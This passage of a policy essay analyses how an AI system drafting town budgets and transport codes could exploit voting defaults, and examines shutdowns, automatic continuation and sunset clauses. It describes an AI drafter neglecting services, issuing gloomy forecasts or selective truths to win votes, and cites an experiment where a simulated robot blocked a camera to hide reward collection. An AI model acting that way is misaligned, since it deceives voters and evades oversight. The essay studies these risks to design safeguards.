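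Developers could try to remove the incentive through training. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose scoring a system without counting any benefit it gets by influencing a chosen variable. A drafter trained this way would gain nothing from worsening the buses to win votes. It might still neglect them by accident, because training it to ignore the buses' effect on votes does not train it to maintain them.

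A more recent proposal addresses plans that unfold over several steps. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues train a system without rewarding any step for what it later makes possible. Instead, an overseer judges whether each step looks like a good idea. In the experiments, ordinary training taught systems to earn high scores through multi-step plans the designers did not want, and the new method prevented this. In one experiment, a simulated robot could block a camera so that nobody would see it collecting extra rewards.

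Neglecting buses now to win a vote in four years is a plan of this kind. Under this method, training would not reward the drafter for how the neglect affects the later vote. But the overseer would still have to recognise bad maintenance decisions, and postponing one paint job can look sensible. The experiments did not involve public services, so applying their results to a drafter is an extrapolation.

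### Separating drafting from upkeep

A town could also move upkeep from the drafter to a maintenance department with its own protected funds, like the repair fund in the earlier bus example. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from the drafter's decisions to the condition of the buses. The drafter would still benefit if the buses broke down, but it could no longer cause a breakdown by skipping repairs. Unlike special training, this does not require the town to know what the system is trying to achieve.

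The drafter should not set the schedule either, because it could hold back a draft until a contract is about to expire. If the drafter and the maintenance department use copies of the same AI model, a shared bias could undo some of the benefit of separating them, even if the copies never communicate.

Someone other than the drafter should also measure the default. Suppose inspectors cannot detect a quality loss below 25. A drafter that still influenced upkeep could cause almost that much loss before every vote and have it repaired each time. Starting from 100, it would get about 105 approved at the first vote, 110 by the fourth and 120 by the sixteenth. More precise inspections would slow this, but small losses are the most expensive to detect. They also gain the drafter the most per unit of neglect, because the acceptance rule contains a square root.

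Separation also has drawbacks. Whoever runs the buses learns which routes fail and why, and a drafter without that knowledge may write worse policy. A maintenance department that follows a fixed schedule may repaint a bridge that the town plans to demolish next year. The two bodies can also blame each other. In Heo and Wirsching's model, voters struggle to assign blame because politicians choose the policy and other people deliver the service.

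The maintenance department might also use its position for its own ends. New York's police did not draft the budget, and job protections made it hard for politicians to punish them, yet they seem to have slowed their work to pressure the council. A department independent of the drafter would therefore also need published inspections and some way for residents to replace its managers.

City government offers a partial comparison. Coate and Knight find that public spending is lower in cities where voters elect the mayor and council separately than in cities run by a council and its manager. This fits the idea that dividing power restrains spending, although their study does not concern upkeep. Their theory also predicts that a majority of citizens could prefer either system, because people do not always want lower spending.

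A small town may not be able to afford two departments and an inspector. It could get some of the same protection by having repairs continue automatically and requiring the drafter to publish a reason before stopping one. The drafter could still stop a repair, but residents would know before they voted and would have time to ask a court or the council to reverse the decision.

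## Votes by citizens who cannot judge the draft or the default

Keeping the buses in good repair protects residents only if they know a no vote would leave them with good buses. In the setter model, everyone knows the default, but people actually vote according to what they believe it is. Oregon's voters, for example, seem to have overlooked state aid that their schools would have received whatever the result. A drafter that also writes the official forecast of what a no vote would bring can therefore change the result without changing the bus service.

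### A gloomy forecast

In the running example, the decisive voter's ideal is 100. She accepts a draft of up to 120 if the default is 80, and up to 160 if the default is 40. If the default is really 80 but the drafter forecasts 40 and she believes it, the drafter can pass a draft of 160 without changing the actual default.

This is worse for her than a default that really is bad. A voter who knows the default never ends up with something she likes less than the default, because she can reject the draft. Here she ends up 60 away from her ideal, when a no vote would have left her 20 away.

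She doesn't have to believe the forecast completely. If she thinks 80 and 40 are equally likely, and dissatisfaction is measured by squared distance, her expected dissatisfaction with a no vote is the average of 400 and 3,600, which is 2,000. She will accept a draft up to about 145. The drafter gets more than 60 percent of the gain it would get if she fully believed the forecast.

The drafter can also gain without saying anything false. Suppose it knows that spending would stay at 100 if the draft were rejected, but announces only that spending would be between 80 and 120. A voter who treats 80 and 120 as equally likely will accept a draft that spends 120, but would accept nothing above 100 if they knew the true figure.

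Perfectly rational voters would ignore a drafter's unsupported forecast that rejecting its draft will turn out badly, because the drafter wants them to believe this whatever the facts are. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, a proposer gains nothing from unverifiable claims for a similar reason. Such a forecast works only on people who trust the drafter more than its incentives justify, and experiments suggest there could be many of them.

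### How well AI systems persuade people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were chatting with an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

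One group of human persuaders consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. AI systems also moved opinion by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by about 21 pence.

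AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

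A drafter might not need personal data to persuade people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which factual detail persuaded people more than tailoring messages to each person did, though studies of tailoring have had conflicting results.

Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to protect a town that votes a week after residents talk to the drafter. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policy positions, with no binding vote and no default to forecast, so we can't convert the results into a number of votes.

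### True but partial information

A drafter required to tell the truth could still choose what to investigate. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* models a proposer and a voter, neither of whom knows the voter's ideal policy. The proposer can commission a study of it and must publish the result truthfully, but decides how detailed the study will be. The default is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1.

If the voter's ideal policy is certain to lie on the proposer's side of the default, a risk-averse proposer does best with no study. The voter accepts any policy up to twice as far from the default as her expected ideal, so more information would make the outcome less predictable without raising the average. A study can help the proposer only if the voter's ideal might lie on the other side of the default.

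Suppose the default is 0, a voter's ideal policy is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and both she and the proposer judge policies by squared distance from their ideals. Without a study, her expected ideal is 0, so she rejects every positive proposal. The best study for the proposer reveals only whether her ideal is above −1/3. This happens two times in three and raises her expected ideal to 1/3, so she approves a policy at 2/3. Half of these approvals are mistakes, because a voter whose true ideal is below 1/3 is closer to the default than to the policy. If she instead learned her exact ideal after the proposer had fixed its proposal, the proposer would still choose 2/3, but the proposal would pass only one time in three.

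With a similar calculation, we can show why a drafter that wants high spending would rather leave uncertainty about the default unresolved. Suppose a no vote is equally likely to leave the town with a sound service at a spending level of 100 or with the same spending and a quality loss of 1,600. If nobody investigates, the decisive voter expects a quality loss of 800 and will accept spending of up to 128. If a study reveals which default the town would get, the drafter can pass 140 half the time and nothing above 100 the other half, for an average of 120.

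### The cherry-picking trap

So far we have assumed that voters understand the draft. But an AI-written transport code might run to hundreds of pages that few residents could evaluate. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies how a sensible person should vote in that position.

In the model, a proposer who alone knows which policies are feasible picks one, and a single voter approves it or keeps the default. The default is worth 0 to both. In the main example, a policy worth x to the proposer is worth 2 − x to the voter. Values of x are random and average 1, and about 86 percent of feasible policies benefit both sides. The voter would gain on average from a policy picked at random, but the proposer prefers a high x, and any policy with x above 2 harms the voter.

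Suppose there are eight feasible policies and a one-in-four chance that the voter can evaluate the proposal, but the proposer doesn't know whether she can. The proposer often has to choose between its favourite policy, which would harm her, and a safer one, its favourite among the policies that would also benefit her. A voter who can evaluate the proposal approves only the safer policy.

If a citizen approved every proposal she could not evaluate, the proposer's favourite policy would pass three times in four. The proposer would then choose it whenever it was worth at least a third more to the proposer than the safer policy, which happens often enough that she would do better to reject what she could not evaluate. But if she did reject all such proposals, harmful ones would never pass, so the proposer would offer a beneficial one whenever it could, and rejecting proposals she could not evaluate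 would be a mistake.

In equilibrium, the citizen approves about 17 percent of the proposals she cannot evaluate. The proposer's favourite policy then passes about 13 percent of the time and the safer policy about 38 percent, so the proposer offers its favourite only if it values that policy about three times as much as the safer one. As a result, 84 percent of proposals would benefit both sides, but only 34 percent pass. About 21 of those percentage points come from proposals she can evaluate, and 13 from proposals she approves blindly.

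When a voter cannot evaluate a proposal, her expected gain from approving it is exactly zero, so it is not foolish to reject many proposals even though 84 percent of them are good. The good ones usually leave her only slightly better off, because the proposer picks the one that is best for itself, while the bad ones can leave her much worse off.

Better drafters can make this problem worse. The problem is small when there are three or fewer feasible policies. As the number grows, the proposer almost always offers something beneficial, but the approval rate falls towards 25 percent because almost only the voters who can evaluate the proposal still approve it. An AI system that can write thousands of drafts resembles a proposer with very many policies to choose from, although Ali and colleagues do not model AI.

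A faster proposer can also leave both sides worse off. In a version of the model where the proposer searches for policies over time, it can hold out for one that suits it better, and the voter knows this. In one example, doubling the search speed cuts the proposer's expected payoff by 44 percent and the voter's by 35 percent. Over part of the range, however, the voter gains from a faster proposer because she gets equally good proposals sooner.

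In a town, the one-in-four chance would be the chance that the decisive voter can evaluate the draft. The model may not fit exactly, because real residents could ask an expert or a neighbour. But if it is roughly right, careful citizens will often reject drafts, even from a drafter that usually has something good to offer, so they need a default they can live under for some time.

### How a bad default gets blind approval

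A bad default would bring the approval rate back up. The simplest case in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* shows how, because nobody can evaluate the proposal and the proposer always offers its favourite. If there are K feasible policies, the voter's expected payoff from approving is

2 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

With a default worth 0, she approves as long as this is positive, which holds for up to three policies. The paper does not vary the default, so we calculated the last two rows of the table ourselves by applying the same formula to worse defaults.

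| Value of the default to the voter | Largest number of policies at which she approves blindly | Her expected payoff from approving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 10 | −0.93 |
| −2 | 30 | −1.99 |

The drafter is no more trustworthy in the last row than in the first. With a default of −1 and ten feasible policies, the voter approves a draft that she expects to leave her much worse off than the original default of 0 would have. She also approves the draft if the default is still worth 0 but the drafter has convinced her that it is worth −1. In that case, she would have been better off voting no.

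### Offering more than one draft

One possible remedy is to make the drafter offer several drafts. If nobody can evaluate them, a voter who wants to approve one must pick at random. A drafter that must offer two offers its two favourites, and the second is less slanted than the first. Ali and colleagues find that this raises the number of feasible policies for which blind approval is reasonable from at most three to at most six.

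Requiring two options lowers the approval rate from about a third to about a quarter when there are eight or more policies and the voter has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate them. The drafter can pair a good policy, for voters who can recognise it, with a harmful one that other voters might pick by accident, so voters who can't tell them apart reject both. The voter still does a little better than with a single proposal, because she can choose the good policy when she can evaluate the options. In the example, when the number of feasible policies is very large, voters who can't evaluate the options approve a menu only if it contains at least 37 percent of those policies. An AI system with a thousand feasible drafts would need to put about 370 of them on the ballot.

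Choosing a draft by lot works better in the model. With eight policies, it raises the voter's expected payoff from 0.10 to 1.03 and the proposer's from 0.58 to 0.90. A town that tried this would have to stop the drafter from filling the pool with drafts it liked.

Menus are much more useful when voters understand the options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) models a voter who knows exactly what she wants and a proposer who doesn't know what she wants. If her ideal is more likely to be close to the default than to the proposer's ideal, the proposer may do best by letting her choose anything between the two, and she often gets exactly what she wants. A town could therefore let citizens choose among several times for the last bus, but a choice among several long transport codes would help much less.

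### Independent forecasts of the default

A town could also have someone other than the drafter publish a forecast of what would happen after a rejection, including how much service would remain, its condition and how long it would last. In the first example, a voter who trusted an accurate forecast would refuse anything above 120, rather than 160.

There seems to be no direct test of this remedy. The closest support concerns voters' ability to judge the draft, not the default. Ali and colleagues find that when voters can seldom evaluate proposals, both the voters and the proposer gain if voters can do so more often. The proposer offers the same mix of policies, but more of them pass. Beyond a certain point, voters approve everything they cannot evaluate, and further improvements help voters but hurt the proposer. A drafter may therefore want voters to understand its draft, but it has no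 such reason to want them to know that the default is better than they feared.

A second forecast may not be enough if voters can still see the first. A voter who gives equal weight to an honest forecast of 80 and a gloomy one of 40 still accepts up to 145. A safer rule would bar the drafter from forecasting the default or answering voters' questions about it. But the drafter may have the best information about the service, so it should have to give the forecasters its data. If the town lets the drafter talk to voters, limiting its replies to human length and speed should make it less persuasive, but residents would also get less information.

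It may help to publish the forecast of the default only after the drafter has finalized its draft. When the voter in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* learns her exact ideal, the proposer does better if it also learns that ideal before writing the proposal. By analogy, a drafter that must write before the forecast comes out cannot ask for exactly the most that voters will accept once they see the forecast. Delaying the forecast achieves little if the drafter can predict the default as well as the forecasters can.

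Forecasts of the default are also hard to check. If citizens approve the draft, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had rejected it, so nobody can expose an exaggerated forecast that persuaded them. The town could judge forecasters by what happens when drafts fail, but the few drafts that fail may be unusual.

Accurate forecasts can leave voters worse off. Suppose residents expect a default of 80 when it is really 40. The drafter can pass no more than 120, but once residents learn the truth, it can pass 160. Their optimism limits what the drafter can pass, but it is also risky, because they would get 40 if they rejected a draft. An independent forecast can stop the drafter from exaggerating how bad the default is, but if the default really is bad, the town needs to improve it.

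## Shutdown or automatic continuation when a budget is not approved

If the United States Congress and the president do not agree on funding in time, much of the federal government closes. People can fail to avoid a default like this even when they know how bad it is. Elsewhere, the old budget often continues until a new one is approved. A town setting a default for its own budget votes must also choose between a shutdown and continuing the old budget.

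### How a missed deadline came to close the government

Congress is supposed to pass its regular spending bills, now twelve of them, before each fiscal year begins on 1 October. According to *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026), a history by the Congressional Research Service, Congress has done so for only four fiscal years since 1977. It usually passes a continuing resolution instead, a temporary law that continues funding at roughly last year's rate. If it passes neither, there is a funding gap.

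The Antideficiency Act generally forbids federal agencies to spend or promise money that Congress has not appropriated. For years, agencies kept running during funding gaps because they did not think the Act required them to close. They postponed travel and new contracts, and Congress later approved what they had spent. Six gaps of 8 to 17 days occurred in fiscal years 1977 to 1980, and none led to a shutdown.

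In two opinions in 1980 and early 1981, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti interpreted the act more strictly. He concluded that, without an appropriation, agencies generally could not employ staff except to wind down operations, protect life or property, or do other work that the law authorized. His opinions made the default much worse, though Congress had not amended the act.

Some work continues during a shutdown. The Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026) explains that Department of Homeland Security programmes funded by fees or by unexpired money from earlier years carry on as usual. Other staff must keep working without pay if their jobs protect life or property, and several administrations have included law enforcement in this group. The remaining staff go home. Everyone receives back pay afterwards, so taxpayers also pay the staff who went home for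 the time they did not work.

### Three lapses in seven months

Congress had passed none of the year's spending bills by 1 October 2025, so funding lapsed across the government until 12 November, a gap of 42 full days, or 43 as newspapers generally count it. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to proceed, so the Democratic minority could block funding. According to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*, Democrats wanted to make expiring health insurance subsidies permanent and reverse recent cuts to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. They got neither, and the law that ended the shutdown funded a few departments for the full year and the rest until 30 January.

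The Congressional Budget Office published *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* two weeks before the 2025 shutdown ended, with estimates of what shutdowns of different lengths would cost. The shutdown lasted six weeks, which the report estimated would delay $54 billion of federal spending and reduce output by $28 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The economy would later recover most of that output but permanently lose about $11 billion because some 650,000 employees had not worked.

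White House economists gave a much higher figure, about $15 billion a week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026). Neither figure includes the inconvenience to people who couldn't get a service they needed. The shutdown also held up $5.3 billion in loans to 10,000 small businesses.

Funding lapsed again on 31 January 2026, for three full days, in the departments covered by six of the spending bills. It lapsed a third time on 14 February, only at Homeland Security. Democrats refused to fund that department without new limits on immigration enforcement after federal agents shot and killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis in January. The White House had just decided to end its immigration operation in Minnesota, a decision its budget director described as a concession to Democrats, according to Bloomberg Government's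 *White House Orders Homeland Security Shutdown as Funding Lapses*.

The lapse did little to stop the disputed activity. A 2025 law had given the department $10 billion for border security, and the administration used this money to pay about 70,000 law enforcement staff, including immigration agents. Airport screeners went unpaid for weeks. The department's cybersecurity agency sent home roughly 60 percent of its staff, and by the end of March the Coast Guard had a backlog of 15,000 credentials for merchant sailors.

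On 30 April, after 75 full days, Congress funded most of the department. The law left out Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Border Patrol, and contained none of the restrictions Democrats had demanded. In June, Republicans funded those two agencies through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The bill passed the Senate by 52 to 47 and the House by 214 to 212. It provided almost $70 billion, which the department can commit until the end of fiscal year 2029. There seems to be no official estimate of what this lapse cost the economy.

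### Who can hold out longer

The setter model does not fit these disputes well, because nobody in Congress has the sole right to draft a bill. Either chamber can write a rival bill, the president can veto what Congress passes, and everyone can try again after a rejection. Each side therefore waits for the other to give in, which economists call a war of attrition.

Both sides also suffer during a shutdown. In the setter model, the drafter's suffering would not change which proposals the decisive voter accepts, because her vote depends only on how bad the default is for her. In a war of attrition, however, the side that can bear the shutdown longer has the advantage.

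Suppose winning a dispute is worth 60 points to each of two parties, and the first party loses 1 point for each day of shutdown while the second loses 3. The first can hold out for 60 days before its losses exceed the value of winning, and the second for only 20. If the shutdown were twice as harmful to both, these limits would fall to 30 and 10 days, so the second party would still be likely to give in, but sooner. If someone instead compensated the second party for most of its losses, so that it lost only half a point a day, it could hold out for 120 days and the first party would probably have to concede.

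Making the default proportionally worse for both sides therefore only speeds up the decision, while shifting harm from one side to the other changes who wins. If both parties knew these figures, one would probably give in before the shutdown began. Long shutdowns suggest that at least one side misjudged the other, or that its leaders benefited from being seen to fight.

The Homeland Security dispute partly fits this account. The administration paid immigration agents from other funds, which protected the work it cared about most, while the lapse hit services that Democrats did not want to close. But Republicans could also fund the two disputed agencies without Democratic votes, so Democrats might have lost even if the shutdown had hurt both sides equally.

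### Carrying on under the old budget

The alternative is automatic continuation, which keeps the last approved budget in force until a new one passes. Louk and Gamage (2015) argue for such default budgets in *Preventing Government Shutdowns*, drawing on closures in Washington, California and Minnesota. Congress has considered the idea several times but has never adopted it permanently. It made a narrow exception in 2013, when it guaranteed pay for the armed forces on the eve of a shutdown.

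The leading proposal is the Prevent Government Shutdowns Act, from Republican Senator James Lankford and Democratic Senator Maggie Hassan. If Congress missed a budget deadline, funding would continue for 14 days at a time, and members could not take a recess or travel at public expense until they passed a budget. According to Fox News' *Senate plots permanent end to government shutdowns with bipartisan push*, an attempt to advance the bill failed narrowly in 2023, and in May 2026 Lankford planned to bring it back. In July the House Appropriations Committee was considering it again, according to Free Times' *House Passes Short-Term Funding Bill to Keep Federal Government Open* (2026). The bill had evidently not become law by 30 November, when Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that agencies faced another funding lapse after 11 December.

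One objection to automatic continuation is that Congress would stop writing budgets. A Democratic aide told Fox News that a permanent stopgap would become the default and that Congress would lose one of its few tools for holding the president to account. *Automatic continuing resolutions not a good solution for government*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, adds that the executive would gain power because Congress's detailed instructions on how to use the money would no longer apply. People who want a smaller government would also gain, because they could block new budgets while inflation reduced the value of the old one. Some proposals would also cut funding more the longer the delay lasted.

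A frozen budget also sends money to the wrong places. The centre's *Portman Proposal for Automatic Continuing Resolution Not a Good Solution* notes that a freeze in fiscal year 2020 would not have provided the large increase needed for the once-a-decade national census.

Other governments have versions of automatic continuation, and in Chile the executive's own draft can become the default.

| Place or proposal | What takes effect if no budget passes in time | Who tends to gain from delay |
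| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, current law | Unfunded work stops, apart from protected activities | Whoever bears the closure more easily |
| Lankford and Hassan's bill | Existing funding, renewed every 14 days | Those who prefer last year's budget, and the executive |
| Wisconsin | The old budget | Those who prefer the old budget |
| North Carolina | The recurring part of the old budget | Those who oppose new spending |
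| Germany, Article 111 of the constitution | Spending needed for existing laws, obligations and projects | Supporters of existing programmes |
| Chile | The president's proposed budget, if Congress has not acted within 60 days | The president |

A mild default can last for years, as it did in North Carolina. The governor vetoed the legislature's budget in 2019, partly because he wanted to expand Medicaid, and the state had no full new budget until November 2021. Legislators passed smaller bills for particular needs in the meantime. The governor could refuse the budget, and the legislature could refuse to expand Medicaid, without causing a shutdown.

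When Germany has no approved budget, Article 111 of its constitution lets the government keep institutions running, meet its legal obligations and continue projects for which an earlier budget had already approved money. The government can also borrow up to a quarter of the previous budget's total if revenue falls short. A welfare payment that rises by law can therefore keep rising, while a new programme has to wait. The finance ministry gains some influence because it decides which spending is necessary. After its governing coalition collapsed in late 2024, Germany operated this way until the autumn of 2025.

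Chile's rule helps the drafter most. The Chilean Congress can cut many items in the president's budget but cannot add spending, and if it does not finish in time, the president's version takes effect as written. In the running example, the drafter could propose 170 and hope that nobody organised a response before the deadline. A town with a similar rule would treat its citizens' failure to act as approval.

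Delay can also help whoever expects to be stronger later. In November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, then pushed for another stopgap into early 2027 to give her party more leverage over the full-year budget. The Republican chair of the House committee wanted to finish as many full-year bills as possible before his party lost its majority. A stopgap made waiting easier for Democrats than a shutdown would have.

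### Do shutdown rules make budgets punctual?

American states are a better place to study this than Congress, because there are many of them and their defaults differ. In the late 1990s, the default in 23 states was an automatic shutdown if the budget was late.

Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) used state budgets to test whether the harm politicians would suffer from failing to agree affects how often they fail. They counted a late budget as a failure and looked at the political and personal harm it would do to lawmakers. That harm depends on a state's institutions and political circumstances, and a rule that closes the government when no budget is approved can increase it. The results supported their argument that officials have more reason to settle when failure would harm them, even if they must compromise on policy.

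*Late budgets* (Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen, 2012) used news reports and surveys of state budget offices to determine when states finished their budgets from 1988 to 2007. It found that 23 percent were late, mainly because of changes in the economy and divided government, in which different parties control the executive and at least part of the legislature. This pattern fits a war of attrition over how far to depart from a baseline budget. Related work by the same researchers links late budgets to higher borrowing costs, so delay can cost a state money even when no office closes.

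In the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, a researcher on a later study explains that divided governments generally take longer to pass a budget, but that in states with shutdown rules they are no more likely to be late than unified ones. The researchers think lawmakers in those states settle because they expect voters to punish them for a closure.

States chose their own rules, so those with shutdown provisions may have had other habits or institutions that kept their budgets on time. The studies also measure when a budget passed, not whether it was good. If Klarner and colleagues are right, a harsh default works by making officials accept terms they would otherwise refuse, which is also how a bad default helps the drafter in the setter model. A budget that passed on time could be a fair compromise, or the side with more to lose could have given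 in early.

A harsh default seems to have pushed federal politicians to settle quickly for about a decade, but it no longer does so reliably. Funding gaps became much shorter after Civiletti's opinions made them more harmful, and none of the nine between late 1981 and 1990 lasted more than three days. Since 1995, however, there have been eight, including gaps of 21, 34, 42 and 75 days.

Fear of a shutdown may also lead legislators only to pass temporary funding on time, without agreeing on a full budget. In August 2026, after two record shutdowns, the Senate voted 90 to 6 for a stopgap nearly two months before the deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate approves funding bill to avoid a shutdown before the election* (2026). Trump signed it on 2 September. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that none of the twelve full-year bills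 had become law by 30 November.

### Weighing punctuality against extraction

Whether a harsh default is worth its risks depends on how quickly the old budget becomes a bad one. In the running example, if rejection closed the service and the closure were bad enough, the drafter could pass its full 170 at once. The decisive voter's dissatisfaction would then be 70 squared, or 4,900.

Now suppose that a rejection leaves last year's spending of 90 in force. Her dissatisfaction starts at 100. If the frozen budget's declining quality added 100 to it each year, she could reject every draft for 48 years before she was as badly off as with the drafter's budget. At 1,000 a year, she would reach that point in less than five years. These rates are invented, but they show why the same rule could suit a library with steady costs and fail a health service during an epidemic.

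Oregon's school budgets give some reason to prefer automatic continuation to shutdown. School boards there asked for more money when rejection would close the schools, and the state's later safety net reduced their bargaining power. But the studies of state budgets suggest that a town with automatic continuation could take longer to reach decisions.

The objection that automatic continuation protects obstruction is weaker in a town than in Congress. A minority of senators can block a spending bill, so automatic continuation could let them keep an old budget that most people want to change. When citizens vote by simple majority, only a majority can reject a draft. The greater danger in the town is that the drafter is more favorable to the old budget than most residents are and never offers a new one.

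It may be possible to keep services open and still press politicians to decide. The Volcker Alliance's *Fuss Budgeting* suggests making legislators forfeit their pay or access to campaign funds for each day without a budget. It also suggests a default of tax increases and spending cuts that both parties would hate, though the public would suffer too if the parties failed to agree. Lankford and Hassan's bill also targets legislators, keeping agencies open but making members stay in Washington. In 2026 the Senate changed its rules to withhold senators' pay during shutdowns, though this may put little pressure on wealthy senators.

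All this evidence concerns human politicians. An AI drafter has no salary, holiday or election to lose, so it could keep proposing the same budget indefinitely while residents went without buses. A shutdown would therefore put pressure only on the residents. To put pressure on the drafting side as well, the town would have to penalise the people who run or supervise the system for delays.

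## Sunset clauses and what follows when a law expires

Automatic continuation lets a drafter keep an old policy by never proposing a new one. A sunset clause prevents this by ending a law or a public body on a set date unless someone renews it. A drafter that wants the policy to survive must put a renewal on the ballot, where citizens can refuse it.

But the clause also makes the default worse. Before the expiry date, a no vote leaves the current policy in force, whereas afterwards it leaves no policy unless the law provides a replacement.

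In the running example, the decisive voter wants spending of 100 and the drafter's target is 170. Suppose the town now spends 150. Without a sunset clause, spending stays at 150, because she would reject any increase and the drafter will not propose a cut. If the budget expires and the default becomes zero, she would accept 170 rather than nothing, so a clause meant to curb an excessive budget raises it by 20.

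The clause works better on programmes that few people want. If the decisive voter wanted only 40, the most she would accept over a default of zero would be 80, so spending would fall from 150 to 80. If she wanted no programme, the programme would end. When the drafter wants more than the town now spends, expiry to zero lowers spending only if the current amount is more than twice the decisive voter's ideal.

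A drafter that wants to shrink a service can also gain from expiry. Suppose spending is at 100 and the drafter's ideal is 30. While the budget continues, the drafter cannot win a vote for a cut. Once the budget has expired, the drafter can offer 30, and the decisive voter will accept it because the alternative is no spending at all. A drafter that wanted to abolish the service could let the budget expire and propose no replacement.

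### The 1978 warning

In 1974 the US Congress passed an act to control the overall federal budget. The Heritage Foundation's *Sunset Proposals* describes how committees then discussed extending the same discipline to individual programmes. They considered sunset review and zero-base budgeting, in which an agency must justify its whole budget, not just the increase since last year. A 1976 bill would have combined the two by requiring Congress to reauthorize spending on programmes, and review each one from a zero base, at least every five years.

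The aim was to get rid of unnecessary and outdated programmes. Most critics shared that aim but thought the reviews would be an enormous task, and they didn't want the armed forces or the federal courts to go to a zero base while awaiting review.

Romer and Rosenthal also objected that, for the many programmes most people want to continue, zero-base review might increase the agencies' power, because legislators would not dare to let an important service end. Zero-base budgeting would be even more likely to have this effect. They suggested that such an agency might adopt the French motto "reculer pour mieux sauter", which means stepping back in order to jump further.

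They thought this was most likely if committees stopped examining requests closely because they had too many reviews to do or were distracted by a crisis such as Vietnam or Watergate. A careful review in which people who wanted less spending could help shape the proposal would reduce the danger. But as long as the agencies controlled the drafts, a default above zero would limit spending on important services more effectively.

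They acknowledge that this part of their article is speculation. They were writing about Congress, but Congress can write its own budget, so the warning applies more directly to a town that votes on an AI's draft.

Their remedy also allows regular reviews without the threat of losing funding. A town could examine its bus service from scratch every five years while funding continued at 90 until voters approved a new budget. In the running example, the drafter could then pass a budget of at most 110.

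### Switzerland's expiring taxes

The Swiss federal government must periodically ask voters for permission to keep levying its two main taxes, the direct federal tax and value added tax. According to the Swiss government's *Federal Decree on the 2021 New Financial Regime* (2018), these taxes raised about 43.5 billion francs in 2016, roughly two thirds of federal revenue, and the constitution allowed them only until the end of 2020. On 4 March 2018, citizens voted on whether to extend them to the end of 2035.

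The default was drastic. Müller (2018) warned before the vote that the federal government would run out of money unless the measure passed. The drafters were the Federal Council, which is the Swiss cabinet, and parliament. Under the setter model, a drafter in this position could have asked for much higher taxes if it wanted them, yet the Swiss government said the proposal would not raise taxes at all. It won 84.1 percent of the vote on a turnout of 53.9 percent, and the Swiss Federal Statistical Office recorded no canton against it. (A change to the constitution needs a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters.)

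The Federal Council first proposed removing the time limit altogether, but Müller reports that the proposal met opposition. According to Swissinfo, the political right wanted a term of only ten years and the left wanted no limit. Parliament settled on 15 years. Neither alternative was on the ballot, so the 84.1 percent does not show how many people preferred 15 years.

Such a bad default did not lead to a worse draft, probably in part because the drafters and the citizens wanted much the same thing, as all the parties supported the measure. Critics could also press for a different term while parliament was still working on the text. And the vote took place almost three years before the taxes were due to expire. If citizens had said no, the government would have had time to return with a ten-year term, so the real alternative was another vote rather than the loss of the tax revenue. A first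 vote in December 2020 would have been a much harder test of the setter model.

Swiss citizens can also put their own proposals on the ballot, as opponents of the broadcasting licence fee did on the same day. If a town copied the expiring tax but let only an AI write the renewal and held the vote just before the deadline, it would have the Swiss default without these protections.

### A Texas medical board held hostage

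In Texas, some state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature passes a "sunset bill" to renew them. In 2017, five agencies needed renewal, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Community Impact (2017) cites a Senate analysis which found that the five together regulated more than 200,000 jobs. The Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends* reports that without a renewal, the board would have begun to wind down on 1 September and the law governing medical practice would have ended the same day.

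The dispute over renewal had little to do with doctors. Near the end of the regular session, the Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative House members, blocked a House bill that would have kept the agencies going. Renewal then depended on the Senate, where Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick presided. According to The Texas Tribune's *Here’s everything you need to know about the must-pass “sunset" bills* (2017), Patrick threatened to hold back the renewal unless legislators acted on two other bills. One would have regulated which bathrooms transgender people could use, and the other would have required voter approval when local tax collections rose by 5 percent.

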